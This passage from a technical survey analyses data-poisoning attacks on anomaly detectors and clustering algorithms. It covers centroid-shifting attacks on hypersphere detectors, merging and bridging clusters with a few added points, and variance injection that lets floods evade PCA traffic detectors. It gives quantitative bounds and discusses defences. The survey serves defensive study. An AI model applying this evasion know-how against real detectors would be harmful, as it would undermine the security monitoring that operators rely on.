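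Dropping the oldest point is worse for the operator than the average-out rule. Kloft and Laskov remark that one can analyse the oldest-out rule in a similar way, but the rate is different. The average-out rule removes a point at the current centroid, so each injected point moves the centroid by $1/n$ of a radius. The oldest-out rule first removes clean points, which lie around the original centre, so each injected point moves the centroid by $(D+1)/n$ radii, where $D$ is the number of radii it has already moved. After $n$ injected points the centroid has moved by $e - 1$, or about 1.7 radii, instead of 1. Once the clean points are gone, the speed settles at about two radii per $n$ points. To move the centroid three radii when $n = 1{,}000$, the attacker needs roughly 1,670 points instead of 3,000.

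The detector can instead drop the nearest neighbour of the new point. This preserves the variety of the window, and the centroid should hardly move because each injected point replaces a similar one. The gain is $(x - x_j)\cdot a/(nr)$, where $x_j$ is the dropped point, and the attacker looks for the point $x$ inside the sphere that maximises it. Kloft and Laskov simulated the attack on 100 points from a Gaussian distribution, with between 2 and 100 dimensions and 500 injected points per run. The centroid's displacement grew linearly with the number of injected points in every case. It grew slowly in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it grew slightly faster than under the average-out rule.

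They explain the effect with a rough volume argument. Suppose each of the $n$ points owns a small ball of radius $\rho$, and together the balls fill the sphere. Volume in $d$ dimensions grows with the $d$-th power of the radius, so

$$\rho \approx r \, n^{-1/d}$$

For $n = 100$, this gives 10% of the sphere's radius in two dimensions and about 95% in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, so replacing it moves the centroid about as much as replacing any other point.

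### An attacker with only part of the traffic

So far, every incoming point has come from the attacker. On a working system, legitimate traffic also arrives and pulls the centroid back. Kloft and Laskov model this by letting each new point come from the attacker with probability ν and from a harmless distribution otherwise. The harmless points have mean $c_0$, and for now the detector accepts all of them.

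Consider the average-out rule and suppose the centroid has already moved by $D$. An injected point moves it forward by $1/n$. A harmless point lies on average at the original centre, a distance $D$ behind the current one, so it moves the centroid back by $D/n$. The expected change per incoming point is therefore

$$\frac{\nu - (1-\nu)D}{n}$$

This is positive at first and shrinks as $D$ grows. It reaches zero at

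$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

where the two pulls cancel. Starting from $D = 0$, the expected displacement after $i$ incoming points (counting both kinds) is

$$E(D_i) = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]$$

which approaches the ceiling but never exceeds it. An attacker with 5% of the traffic has a ceiling of 0.053 radii. With 20% it is 0.25, with half the traffic it is 1, and reaching $D = 3$ takes more than 75%. In general he needs a share of at least $D/(1+D)$.

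This limit is much stronger than the exponential one, because an attacker can't exceed it by injecting points for longer. It doesn't depend on the window length, so a longer window only delays the attack, which reaches 95% of the limit after about $3n/(1-\nu)$ incoming points. With a growing memory, the limit is the same, but the attack approaches it even more slowly.

An attack fails when the required displacement is larger than the ceiling. A misprint at this point in the 2012 paper reverses one inequality, which wrongly implies that an attack fails when the target is close.

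The ceiling also applies to the expected displacement, whereas the attacker needs the detector to accept his target only once. Kloft and Laskov prove that the variance of $D$ goes to zero as the window and the number of points grow. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 and ν = 5%, the centroid followed the predicted curve closely. If the harmless points spread evenly over a disc, the long-run standard deviation of $D$ at ν = 5% is about 0.001 with a window of 100,000 but about 0.04 with a window of 100, which is nearly as large as the ceiling. Their conclusion that such an attack fails however long it continues is therefore sound for long windows but unreliable for short ones.

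### When the detector starts rejecting harmless points

As the sphere moves towards the target, legitimate points on the side away from the target fall outside the boundary, and the detector flags them and stops learning from them. These points are the furthest behind the centroid, so they had been pulling it back the hardest.

Losing them increases the attacker's share of the data that the detector learns from. If he sends 10% of the traffic and the detector rejects half of the harmless points, his effective share is

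$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.45} \approx 18\%$$

As the sphere moves further, the detector can reject more harmless traffic, which speeds up the displacement. If it rejects all harmless traffic, the attacker has full control and can move the centroid by one radius for every $n$ points he sends, without limit.

Kloft and Laskov's defence uses the false alarms as a warning. The operator sets a limit α on the false positive rate and, if the rate exceeds it, throws away the current centroid and goes back to the clean one. (A milder version only stops further updates.) While the detector is below the limit, it rejects at most a share α of harmless points. This can help the attacker in two ways. The backward pull can fall from $(1-\nu)D$ to $(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)D$. The remaining harmless points may also no longer average out at the original centre, because the missing ones lay up to one radius behind it,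 and this adds a forward pull of at most $(1-\nu)\alpha$. Setting the forward and backward pulls equal gives the new ceiling:

$$E(D) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

With α = 0, this is the old ceiling of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, a limit of 0.5% raises the ceiling only from 0.053 to 0.058, while a limit of 10% raises it to 0.17. The reset therefore stops the runaway process that would otherwise carry the attacker far above $\nu/(1-\nu)$, but it doesn't push him below that value. An attacker whose target lies under the ceiling may reach that target without ever triggering the reset.

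The proof also needs the harmless data to be symmetric along the line to the target, so that the resets don't favour the attacker. Some kernels break this symmetry. Kloft and Laskov say that the bounds remain sharp in practice, but they ran their main experiments with a linear kernel, so their results are weak evidence that this holds for other kernels.

If the defence's limit is too low, the detector almost never updates, and if it is too high, the attack gets through unnoticed. The operator also has to estimate the false positive rate, which requires someone to check which alarms are false. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough of it for a confident estimate. At a true rate of 0.5%, a thousand harmless requests produce five false alarms on average, but three or eight would not be unusual.

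Drift in legitimate data is a more serious problem because it also raises the false positive rate, as in the Gaussian example from the previous section. A reset would then restore an outdated centroid, so the false alarms would continue. An attacker could even trigger resets on purpose to stop a detector from adapting.

### Twenty exploits against recorded web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested their theory on ten days of web requests recorded at a Fraunhofer research institute. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 requests at random as harmless data. The malicious data were 69 instances of 20 exploits from Metasploit, a toolkit for testing whether systems are vulnerable. They represented each request by how often it contains each sequence of three bytes, and scaled the resulting vector to length one. Both the traffic and the features are now dated, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a present-day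 detector would perform, but the study is still a useful check on whether the geometry holds on real data.

Without an attacker, the detector averaged 0.987 out of a perfect 1 on a measure that covers only false positive rates below 1%.

In the full-control test, the detector used the nearest-out rule with a window of 250 requests. All 20 attacks succeeded, after the attacker replaced between 2% and 35% of the window (about 5 to 88 requests). The attacks again progressed linearly, at roughly half the speed of $i/n$. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower progress to the approximations that a real attack requires. The attacker has to send a request rather than a vector, and finding the request that best matches a given vector is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an efficient general method. Approximate solutions tend to produce long requests, which an administrator might notice.

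For attackers with a limited share, Kloft and Laskov fitted the detector to 1,000 requests and set the radius so that it rejected 0.1% of harmless traffic. They then measured how far each exploit lay outside the boundary. That distance, in radii, is the displacement the attacker needs, and the formula $D/(1+D)$ converts it into a critical share of the traffic. Here are five of the 20:

| Exploit | Displacement needed | Critical share |
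|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| AWStats ConfigDir execution | 0.067 | 6.3% |
| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| Edirectory Host | 0.153 | 13.2% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Fifteen of the exploits have critical shares between 13% and 15.2%, and the other five are below 10%. (The 2012 text summarises the range as 5 to 20 percent, but the figures support the 5–15% given in the 2010 paper.)

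All of these exploits lie surprisingly close to the boundary, probably in part because of the scaling. Two count vectors scaled to length one are never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart, which limits how far anything can lie outside a sphere wide enough for 99.9% of harmless requests. At these distances, the exponential protection of a growing memory makes almost no difference.

Kloft and Laskov then simulated the attack with the WebDAV exploit as the target, using the average-out rule. It failed when the attacker had 5%, 10% or 14% of the traffic, and succeeded at 16%. This matches the theory, which limits the centroid's displacement to 0.163 for a 14% share and 0.190 for a 16% share, when the attacker needed 0.179. With the WebAdmin exploit, the attack failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%, again on either side of the predicted value. The simulations agree well with the theory, though they cover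 only two exploits and six traffic shares.

A limited share also slows the attack. If the attacker supplies 16% of incoming points and the window is 1,000, the expected displacement reaches 0.179 after about 3,340 incoming points. About 535 of these come from the attacker, three times the 179 he would need with full control.

Whether a 15% share is a serious obstacle depends on the site. The site Kloft and Laskov recorded received about 14,500 requests a day, so an attacker would have to add 2,600 a day to make up 15.2% of the total. That is one every 33 seconds, which a single computer can easily send. For the WebAdmin exploit, about 850 a day would be enough. On highly visible sites, Kloft and Laskov argue that the necessary traffic could be prohibitively expensive, which seems right.

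To find a practical limit on false positives, they also tracked how many harmless requests the detector rejected during simulated attacks on the WebDAV target, and concluded that 0.5% was reasonable. The measurement was coarse because the test set held 500 requests, so a single rejection changed the rate by 0.2 percentage points. Putting α = 0.5% into the second bound lowers the share guaranteed to be safe from 15.2% to about 14.8% for WebDAV, and from 5.5% to about 5.0% for WebAdmin.

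### What happens when the assumptions fail

The ceiling assumes that the mean of the harmless data never moves, although change in the harmless data is the reason for updating the detector in the first place. If that mean shifts by $m$ radii towards the target, the same balance of pulls gives

$$D = m + \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

so honest drift adds directly to what the attacker can achieve. With a drift of 0.1 radii towards the WebDAV exploit, the critical share falls from 15.2% to 7.3%. With a drift of 0.179, no poisoning is necessary. The web-traffic study couldn't reveal this problem, because it drew its harmless requests at random from a pool covering all ten days, which removes any trend over time.

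The attacker's share can also vary, even if he sends requests at a constant rate. Suppose he sends 100 an hour to a site that receives 1,500 legitimate requests an hour by day and 200 by night. His share is about 6% during the day and 33% at night, which raises the ceiling from 0.07 to 0.5. A window of 1,000 requests covers little more than three hours of night traffic, so the centroid has time to move toward the higher ceiling. An operator should therefore calculate the bound from the highest share an attacker could hold for about as long as the window lasts, which may be much higher than his average share.

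Many real systems also violate the assumption of a fixed radius. Kloft and Laskov defend it by arguing that operators usually tune this threshold by hand, and that automatic updates would let an attacker poison the radius too. For example, if the operator regularly resets the radius so that 1% of all incoming points fall outside, an attacker who sends 2% of the traffic can place all his points at any distance, and the radius will grow until it reaches them. He then needs neither the 5.5% for the nearest exploit nor the 15.2% for the farthest. Computing the radius from accepted points only stops this attack, but cutting off another 1% at every refit tends to shrink the sphere.

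The size of a fixed radius also matters, because $D$ is measured in radii. Barreno and colleagues point out that a tight sphere is harder to move. A target 3 units from the centre requires $D = 2$ when the radius is 1 and $D = 3$ when the radius is 0.75. However, the smaller radius produces a higher false positive rate.

How much a clean start matters depends on the detector. With a fixed window and a limit on the attacker's share of the points, the effect of early contamination fades as old points leave the window. The displacement then returns to the same ceiling as after a clean start, provided the detector still accepts harmless traffic. If the sphere starts more than two radii from the harmless mean, it may contain no harmless points, in which case the acceptance rule keeps legitimate traffic out and the detector can't recover by itself. Resetting to a saved copy doesn't help if that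 copy is also contaminated. With a growing memory, early poison loses its influence more slowly, and an attacker present from the first day has far fewer clean points to outweigh.

The assumption of full knowledge favours the attacker, but partial knowledge reduces his progress only by a constant factor. If he misjudges the direction to the target by 30 degrees, each point still gains 87% of the maximum. If he places his points at 80% of the true radius, each gains 80%. Overestimating the radius is worse, because the detector rejects the points, but he may be able to learn from the rejections. When each point gains only half the maximum, as in the full-control test on web traffic, the critical share for the WebDAV exploit rises from about 15% to 26%. This gives the operator a useful but unreliable margin, since a better-informed attacker would remove it.

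A sphere is a very simple model of normal data, but Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) use it in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* as a theoretical basis for understanding attacks on training data before they turn to practical systems. Kloft and Laskov's bounds also apply in the space that a kernel defines, because their proofs need only distances and dot products. The bounds may overestimate the attacker there, since some of the ideal attack points correspond to no real input. By the same reasoning, the bounds apply to a centroid computed from the embeddings of a frozen encoder. If the operator also retrains the encoder, the embeddings of old and new points can move together, and the proofs do not limit how far.

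## How few added points can merge or split clusters

The sphere in the previous section moves in small, bounded steps. With several clusters, a boundary can also jump, because adding a few points can make a completely different partition of the data the best one.

Take *k*-means again, with $k = 2$ and 100 points each at 0 and 10. Someone adds $m$ points at 30, and the operator refits the model. *k*-means looks for the partition with the lowest cost, which is the sum of squared distances from the points to their centroids. Here it has two serious options. It can put the new points in a cluster with the points at 10, or give them their own cluster and merge the groups at 0 and 10. The costs are

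$$\text{groups stay apart: } \frac{100\,m}{100+m}\cdot 20^2 \qquad\qquad \text{groups merge: } \frac{100\cdot 100}{200}\cdot 10^2 = 5{,}000$$

| Points added at 30 | Cost if 0 and 10 stay apart | Cost if they merge | Best centroids | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4,912 | 5,000 | 0 and 12.5 | 6.2 |
| 15 | 5,217 | 5,000 | 5 and 30 | 17.5 |

The first 14 added points move the boundary from 5 to 6.2, and the fifteenth moves it to 17.5. If the anomaly score is the distance to the nearest centroid, scores change just as sharply. The added points' scores drop from 17.5 to 0, and the score of an intrusion at 5 would drop from 5 to 0. The 200 legitimate points now all score 5.

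The position of the added points matters a great deal. Suppose two groups of $N$ points lie a distance $d$ apart, and the attacker places his points a distance $L$ beyond one of them. Comparing the same two costs shows that the groups merge when

$$m > \frac{N}{2(L/d)^2 - 1}$$

The attacker needs more points than a group contains at $L = d$, and about a seventh as many at $L = 2d$. In the example, a single point at 82 is enough.

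An acceptance rule would probably stop this attack, because the points at 30 start out far from both centroids. But systems that cluster malware or customers are often meant to find new groups, so they can't reject every point far from the existing clusters.

The number of points an attacker needs also depends on the fitting procedure. *k*-means implementations usually run Lloyd's algorithm, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centroid and recomputing the centroids. It stops when nothing changes, even if another partition has a lower sum of squared distances. If the operator starts it from the old centroids at 0 and 10, the groups stay apart until the attacker has added more than 100 points. A more thorough search makes this attack easier, because 15 points are enough to merge the groups if the operator tries many random starts and keeps the result with the lowest sum.

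### Breakdown, dissolution and isolation

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can move it arbitrarily far. It is about one half for a median but practically zero for a mean, because a single sufficiently distant point can move the mean any distance. Hennig (2023), in *Some issues in robust clustering*, notes that the same is true of a cluster mean in *k*-means.

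This measure suits clustering poorly. In the jump example, no centroid moves beyond 30, yet both original groups lose their clusters. Linkage clustering has no centroids to track. If the software chooses the number of clusters from the data, the number of parameters can also change.

Hennig (2008), in *Dissolution point and isolation robustness*, therefore looks at which points belong together. After the addition, he compares each original cluster $C$ with the most similar new cluster $D$, counting only the original points. The similarity is the number of points they share divided by the number in either:

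$$J(C, D) = \frac{|C \cap D|}{|C \cup D|}$$

A cluster $C$ has dissolved if even its best match has $J \le 1/2$. Its dissolution point is the smallest value of $g/(|C|+g)$ for which $g$ added points can dissolve it. The dissolution point is specific to one cluster in one dataset, so the same method can produce both robust and fragile clusters in the same dataset.

In the example, each group makes up half of the merged cluster, so $J$ is 1/2 and both dissolve. With the added points at 30, dissolving them takes 15/115, or 13%. If the attacker can place points anywhere, it takes only 1/101. If the second group had contained 90 points, the first would have had $J = 100/190$ and survived as the larger part of the merged cluster. With a cutoff of one half, a new cluster can be the surviving version of only one old cluster, so if the number of clusters falls from five to three, at least two have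 dissolved.

A clustering method has isolation robustness if $g$ added points cannot join two clusters that are far enough apart. *k*-means with a fixed $k$ lacks this property, since a single point added far enough away will make it merge two clusters, however wide the gap between them. Single linkage with a fixed cut height $h$ is safer because joining two clusters across a gap $G$ requires a chain of at least $\lceil G/h \rceil - 1$ points, so any given number of points cannot bridge a wide enough gap.

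Choosing the number of clusters from the data also helps, because outliers can then have clusters of their own. Hennig reports that when the Bayesian information criterion, a standard selection rule, is used to choose the number of clusters in a Gaussian mixture, reasonably well separated clusters survive even a large percentage of outliers. No method can be robust if the number is fixed at the wrong value.

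He also questions whether merging the original groups is always a failure. Fifteen points at 30 might be a real new group, and there is no general definition that separates a group of outliers from a small cluster. The user has to decide, for example by setting a minimum cluster size. This gives the operator an awkward choice. A system that ignores any group smaller than 5% of the data resists many small additions, but it also misses a new malware family that makes up 3%. (Trimmed *k*-means, which discards a chosen share of the points, faces the same choice, and a later section covers it.)

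### When small additions have limited effect on k-means

Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) proved in *Clustering Oligarchies* that methods which agree on clean data can respond very differently to a few added points. They call a small set of points with a large influence an oligarchy.

Their results require a limit on how far away the added points can be. Without it, one distant outlier can wreck the output of every standard method they studied. They therefore scale the data so that no two points, original or added, are more than 1 apart.

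The guarantee for *k*-means also depends on how cleanly the original data divide into $k$ clusters. Let $s$ be the largest distance between two points in the same cluster. Any two points in different clusters are more than $\gamma s$ apart, where $\gamma$ is the separation ratio. (The paper uses α for this ratio, but here α is the false positive rate.) The balance $\beta$ is an upper limit on the share of the points in any one cluster, so it is $1/k$ when all clusters have the same size.

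Let $Y$ be the original data and $O$ the added points. The theorem limits δ, the share of pairs of original points that go from being together to being apart or the reverse:

$$\delta \le \frac{8}{\gamma^2}\left(1 + \frac{4\,|O|}{s^2\,|Y|}\right) + 2k\beta^2$$

The proof compares how much a large rearrangement can reduce the *k*-means objective on the added points with how much it increases the objective on the original points. One possible partition keeps the original clusters and puts all the added points into one of them. Every added point is within distance 2 of that cluster's centre, so this raises the total objective by at most $4|O|$. The partition that *k*-means returns can't have a higher objective than this one.

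A very different partition must put many pairs of points from different original clusters in the same cluster. The points in such a pair are at least $\gamma s$ apart, so their squared distances to any shared centroid add up to at least $(\gamma s)^2/2$. With enough such pairs, the total exceeds the allowance of $4|O|$, and *k*-means won't return that partition. Similar bounds hold for *k*-medians, which adds up plain distances instead of squared ones, and *k*-medoids, which also requires each centre to be a data point.

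With 100 clusters of equal size, $s = 0.04$ and $\gamma = 20$, an attacker who increases the number of points by 0.1% can change at most 9% of pairs. If the increase is 1%, the limit is 54%.

The bound is useful only when the added points amount to less than about 3% of the original data. Since $\gamma s$ must be below 1, the part of the bound that depends on the added points is always more than $32\,|O|/|Y|$, so with more additions the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't rule out any outcome.

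The last term is large when there are few clusters. It is at least $2/k$ even if the clusters are perfectly balanced and extremely far apart. For $k = 2$ this is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the two groups in the jump example or for any other two-cluster problem. For $k = 3$ it still allows two thirds of all pairs to change.

With many clusters, the bound is low but can still permit a targeted attack. Merging two of 100 equal clusters changes only about 0.02% of pairs, while the bound's last term alone allows 2%. An attacker could hide one malware family in a harmless cluster without coming near the limit. Unlike the theorem, which covers the clustering as a whole, the dissolution point applies to the particular cluster being targeted.

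Finding the best partition is often too slow, so Ackerman and colleagues also analysed Lloyd's algorithm with repeated random starts. It has a similar guarantee if at least one run starts with a centre in each true cluster. For clusters of equal size and 95% confidence, their proof uses about 74 runs when $k = 3$ and 81,000 when $k = 10$. Fewer may be enough, since the proof uses a loose estimate, but a few restarts would not satisfy the theorem.

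### How k − 1 points can collapse a partition

Ackerman and colleagues' other main theorem covers methods that always find a well-separated partition when one exists. An attacker can exploit this seemingly desirable property.

Adding $k - 1$ points far from the original data and from each other creates an obvious division into $k$ clusters, with all the original data in one cluster and each added point alone in another. A method that always finds such a division when one exists must return it. If the original data formed $k$ equal clusters, at least a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the pairs of original points, or 90% for ten clusters, move from different clusters into the same one. The number of added points needed doesn't grow with the dataset, so nine points can merge ten clusters of a million points each.

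Single, average and complete linkage all have this weakness when they stop at $k$ clusters. Average linkage measures the mean distance between the members of two clusters, and complete linkage measures the largest. *k*-center, which minimises the largest distance from any point to its centre, has the same weakness. So does Lloyd's algorithm if it picks starting centres that are as far apart as possible, because it then picks the added outliers.

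With 100 points at 0 and 100 at 10, adding a single point at 21 causes linkage clustering cut to two clusters to merge the groups, because the gap between 0 and 10 is smaller than the gap between 10 and 21. For *k*-means to merge them, the single point must be at 82. If points can be placed no further than 30, merging the groups takes 15 points at 30.

The attacker must be able to place outliers far from the original data. For linkage methods, the construction works if the original data span less than half of the permitted diameter, so limiting feature values to the range of legitimate data can block it. If the operator cuts the tree at a fixed height instead of asking for $k$ clusters, distant points form their own small clusters and the original groups don't change.

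Users sometimes want a clustering to be sensitive to a few points. Ackerman and colleagues give the example of a town placing fire stations so that the longest journey to any house is short. A few remote houses should then have a large effect on the plan.

### Bridges between clusters

An attacker can also put points in the gap between two clusters to merge them. Dutrisac and Skillicorn proposed this attack, called bridging, and in 2013 Biggio and colleagues tested it on single-linkage clustering, which can merge two clusters if a single point in one is close to a point in the other.

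Let $G$ be the gap between two clusters, and let $w$ be the largest gap that single linkage must close to form either one. Any cut height between $w$ and $G$ gives the right clusters. Adding a point in the middle of the gap between the clusters replaces it with two gaps of $G/2$. If $w$ is larger than $G/2$, every cut low enough to keep the clusters apart then breaks one of them into pieces.

Biggio and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the data, the features and the algorithm. The attacker added one point at a time, choosing among the $k - 1$ gaps between the $k$ current clusters. After each addition, the simulated defender chose the number of clusters that best matched the original clustering. A real operator couldn't do this without knowing the original clustering, so the experiment measures the least damage the added points could do.

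| Data | Original points | Points added (share of total) | Clusters before and after | Pieces of the worst-split cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy shapes | 80 | 20 (20%) | 4, then 7–14 | 3.9 |
| Malware web traffic | 475 | 25 (5%) | about 9, then 20–25 | 2.8 |
| Handwritten 0s, 1s and 6s | 990 | 10 (1%) | 3, then 100 | 33.9 |

The digit clustering collapsed much earlier than the table suggests. The number of clusters reached the maximum of 100 when the attacker had added only two images, or 0.2%. Three clusters have two gaps between them, and the first two images looked like blends of the digits they were meant to connect. Each image has 784 pixel values, so even nearest neighbours are far apart and $w$ was probably almost as large as $G$, which would explain why one point per gap was enough.

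In all three datasets, the main effect was that clusters fragmented. On the digits, very few of the final clusters contained more than one kind of digit. This outcome depends partly on the defender's choice of cut, and a defender who kept the old cut height would have seen merged clusters instead.

Randomly placed points had no effect on the malware or digit clusters, because each one became its own cluster. This fits what Hennig says about letting the number of clusters vary. High dimension therefore protects single linkage from random points but makes it more vulnerable to carefully placed ones.

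The malware system was a simplified version of a published one. It used six features that malware authors can change directly, such as the number of web requests and the average length of the addresses.

Biggio and colleagues also tried to hide samples inside an existing cluster. They altered 100 images of the digit 3 so that the algorithm would group them with the 6s without changing the other clusters. This worked when the largest permitted change to an image was a distance of about 3 to 4, and the altered images still looked much like 3s. At these moderate distances, some of the altered images formed a bridge between the others and the 6s. Larger changes worked less well because those images moved too close to the 6s, so the bridge disappeared and the remaining 3s separated again.

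*Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (Biggio, Rieck and Wressnegger, 2018) describes an attack on Malheur, a working open-source tool that groups malware by behaviour. The paper reports that injecting a very small percentage of samples significantly compromised the tool. The study first appeared in 2014, so it is evidence about tools of that period.

DBSCAN's minimum number of neighbours makes clusters harder to bridge, but doesn't prevent it. With a radius of 1, nine single points spaced one unit apart bridge a gap of 10 under single linkage. If DBSCAN requires five points within the radius (counting the point itself), most points in that chain have only three, so they aren't core points and the chain doesn't join the clusters. Fifteen points spread over the same nine positions are enough to join them.

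Crussell and Kegelmeyer showed in 2015 that an attacker can merge DBSCAN clusters of their choice by adding points to the data, and proposed a defence. One possible target is AnDarwin, which clusters Android apps to find plagiarised ones, because anyone who can publish an app can add a point to its data.

### Moving points that are already there

Some attackers change existing points instead of adding new ones. This normally requires write access, but an attacker can change his own submissions without it, for example by updating his app.

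Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2019), in *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, studied how much damage one altered point can do when there are two clusters. Their attacker takes the point in one cluster that is closest to the other cluster's centroid and searches for a small change to it that makes other, unaltered points switch clusters, an effect they call spill-over. The attacker doesn't know the algorithm but has the data and can rerun the clustering. The attacker also avoids changes that would make the point look like an outlier.

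For *k*-means, the effect is a small slide of the boundary. If a point $x$ leaves a cluster of $n_1$ points with centroid $c_1$, the centroid retreats by

$$\frac{\|x - c_1\|}{n_1 - 1}$$

If a point $x$ moves from the cluster with centroid $c_1$ to the exact position of another cluster's centroid, the second centroid stays where it is, and the boundary between the clusters moves about half as far as $c_1$ does. When the first cluster has 209 points including $x$, $c_1$ moves by $\|x - c_1\|/208$ and the boundary by about $\|x - c_1\|/416$, so only points almost on the boundary can switch clusters at first. More can switch once the centroids are recomputed.

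| Algorithm | Data | Points in the losing cluster | Points that switched, including the altered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-means | Wheat kernels | 79 | 2 |
| *k*-means | Hand postures | 209 | 5 |
| Ward | Large digit images, 3 and 2 | 176 | 2 |
| Ward | Large digit images, 4 and 1 | 192 | 11 |
| Ward | Small digit images, 9 and 8 | 164 | 21 |
| Ward | Small digit images, 4 and 1 | 181 | 24 |

Ward's method is a form of linkage clustering that, at each step, merges the two clusters that least increase the total squared distance from points to their centroids. One altered point can change an early merge, which may move a whole branch of the tree into the other cluster. This probably explains the larger numbers, but the table isn't a direct comparison because the two algorithms ran on different data.

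In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, Cinà, Torcinovich and Pelillo (2020) found that some of the altered images contained impossible pixel values. Forcing these values into the valid range reduced the spill-over from 24 points to 21 on the small images of 4 and 1, and from 11 to 9 on the large images of 3 and 2. Their own attack stays within the range and uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates candidate changes, favouring those that disturb the clustering most. On the same large images, it altered one image and made 12 points switch clusters, with half the maximum change per pixel.

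In their main experiments, Cinà and colleagues used 110 queries to the clustering algorithm to make its output agree substantially less with the original clustering on clothing photographs, colour photographs and newsgroup posts. But they altered up to 60% of the targeted cluster in the clothing data and up to 30% in the newsgroups, so these results aren't evidence that altering a few points is enough to change a clustering.

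Cinà and colleagues found that, on clothing photographs, the attack damaged *k*-means less than spectral clustering, which first maps the data to a new space based on the similarities between points. They clustered the colour photographs using embeddings from a neural network. This improved the initial clusters but did not prevent the attack, and the gap between *k*-means and spectral clustering grew. Running *k*-means 20 times and keeping the clearest result didn't stop the attack on newsgroup posts either. The attack also worked when they designed the changes on one sample of clothing photographs and tested them on another, so the attacker doesn't need the exact data.

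### Choosing where the centres go

An attacker may care more about where the centres are than about merging particular groups. Chhabra, Singla and Mohapatra (2021), in *Fairness Degrading Adversarial Attacks Against Clustering Algorithms*, attacked a form of *k*-median clustering in which every centre must be a data point. Their attacker knows the data and the algorithm, picks the centres he wants, and adds copies of those points until the algorithm selects them. The algorithm minimises the total distance from points to their nearest centres, and each copy adds to that total unless its location is a centre, so enough copies always succeed.

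He chooses centres that divide people unfairly. The measure, called balance, compares each group's share of a cluster with its share of the whole dataset and takes the worst case. It is 1 if every cluster mirrors the population and 0 if some cluster contains nobody from some group. With two clusters, the attack reduced balance to 0 on all three datasets:

| Data | Records | Groups | Balance before | Added points, relative to the data |
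|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customers | 45,211 | Marital status | 0.30 | 0.22% |
| Credit card holders | 30,000 | Education | 0.86 | 0.67% |
| Census records | 10,000 | Race | 0.57 | 6.0% |

For the bank data, this is only about 100 records. With four clusters, the attacker needed 4.2% on the bank data and 3.0% on the credit card data. Balance depends on the worst cluster, so one tiny cluster without any divorced customers is enough to make it 0, even if most people stayed in their clusters.

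Ackerman and colleagues proved that *k*-medians, among other methods, is robust, but the two results are compatible. Their theorem guarantees no robustness with two clusters, and records of age, account balance and call duration are unlikely to form the compact, well-separated groups it requires.

Deep clustering trains a neural encoder together with the clusters, so neither theorem applies directly. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) used a generative network to attack several such models. They could query each model but did not know which one it was. They report that the attack was highly successful, that natural unsupervised defences did not stop it, and that it also significantly reduced the performance of Face++, a commercial face-clustering service. Because the attack relies on queries, it may be closer to evasion than to poisoning,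 so it doesn't establish how few training points could move a deep model's clusters. The models tested are also dated.

Poisoning research on clustering has since turned to making attacks faster and transferable between algorithms, the aims of *Sonic* (2024). Single linkage and *k*-means still follow the same rules as in 2013, so the older experiments still show how a bridge or a distant group of added points affects them.

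## Gradual poisoning of subspace and autoencoder detectors

An attacker moves a centroid by adding points on one side of it. A detector based on principal component analysis (PCA) also learns directions, which an attacker can rotate by adding variance, even if the mean hardly moves.

### How added variance turns a subspace

A PCA detector treats the $K$ directions of largest variance as normal and scores an input by how much of it lies outside them. These directions depend only on variance, so traffic that an attacker generates affects them as much as legitimate traffic does.

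Take two network links whose traffic varies independently around its average, with variances 4 and 1, and let $K = 1$. The leading direction is then the first link, and the anomaly score is the squared deviation on the second. A flood that raises the second link by 5 units scores 25. Now someone adds independent noise with variance $v$ to the second link, so the covariance matrix becomes

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1+v \end{pmatrix}$$

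The leading direction stays on the first link while $v$ is below 3. Once $v$ exceeds 3, the direction turns by 90 degrees and the same flood scores 0.

The noise helps the attacker even before the turn. If the data are Gaussian and the false positive rate α is 5%, the detector at first flags deviations above 1.96 units on the second link. If the operator refits the threshold to keep α at 5%, noise with $v = 2$ raises that limit to 3.39, so a flood of 3 units passes. After the turn, ordinary fluctuations on the first link become the remainder. About 33% of harmless inputs would then raise an alarm at the original threshold. This would be a clear warning unless the operator refits the threshold automatically.

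If the added traffic rises and falls in step with the second link's own traffic, the standard deviations add instead of the variances. The attacker then needs noise with a variance of just over 1 instead of 3, because $(1+1)^2 = 4$. A constant extra load adds no variance.

With many links, the subspace can turn gradually. Suppose a flood of volume δ travels along a route, and let $a$ be a vector with a 1 for every link on that route and a 0 for the others. If the rows of $W$ hold the normal directions, the flood contributes a remainder of length

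$$\delta\,\|a - W^\top W a\| = \delta\,\|a\|\sin\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the route and the normal subspace. If poisoning reduces this angle from 60 to 20 degrees, the attacker can send about 2.5 times the volume for the same remainder.

### Extra traffic on the Abilene network

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported the first measurements of this attack, using recorded traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 nodes. The detector used $K = 4$ directions and measured traffic volumes on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. The attacker controlled one node and wanted to send a denial-of-service flood (enough traffic to overwhelm a victim) through the network without raising an alarm. During the training week, he added extra traffic, called chaff, along the route he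 planned to use.

On clean data, the detector missed about 4% of floods. Chaff that raised the average traffic on the route's links by 4% doubled this false negative rate, and a 10% increase in traffic raised it to 24%. Each training point is a five-minute measurement of the whole network. The attacker alters some of these points but adds none, so the traffic increases are not injected shares ν.

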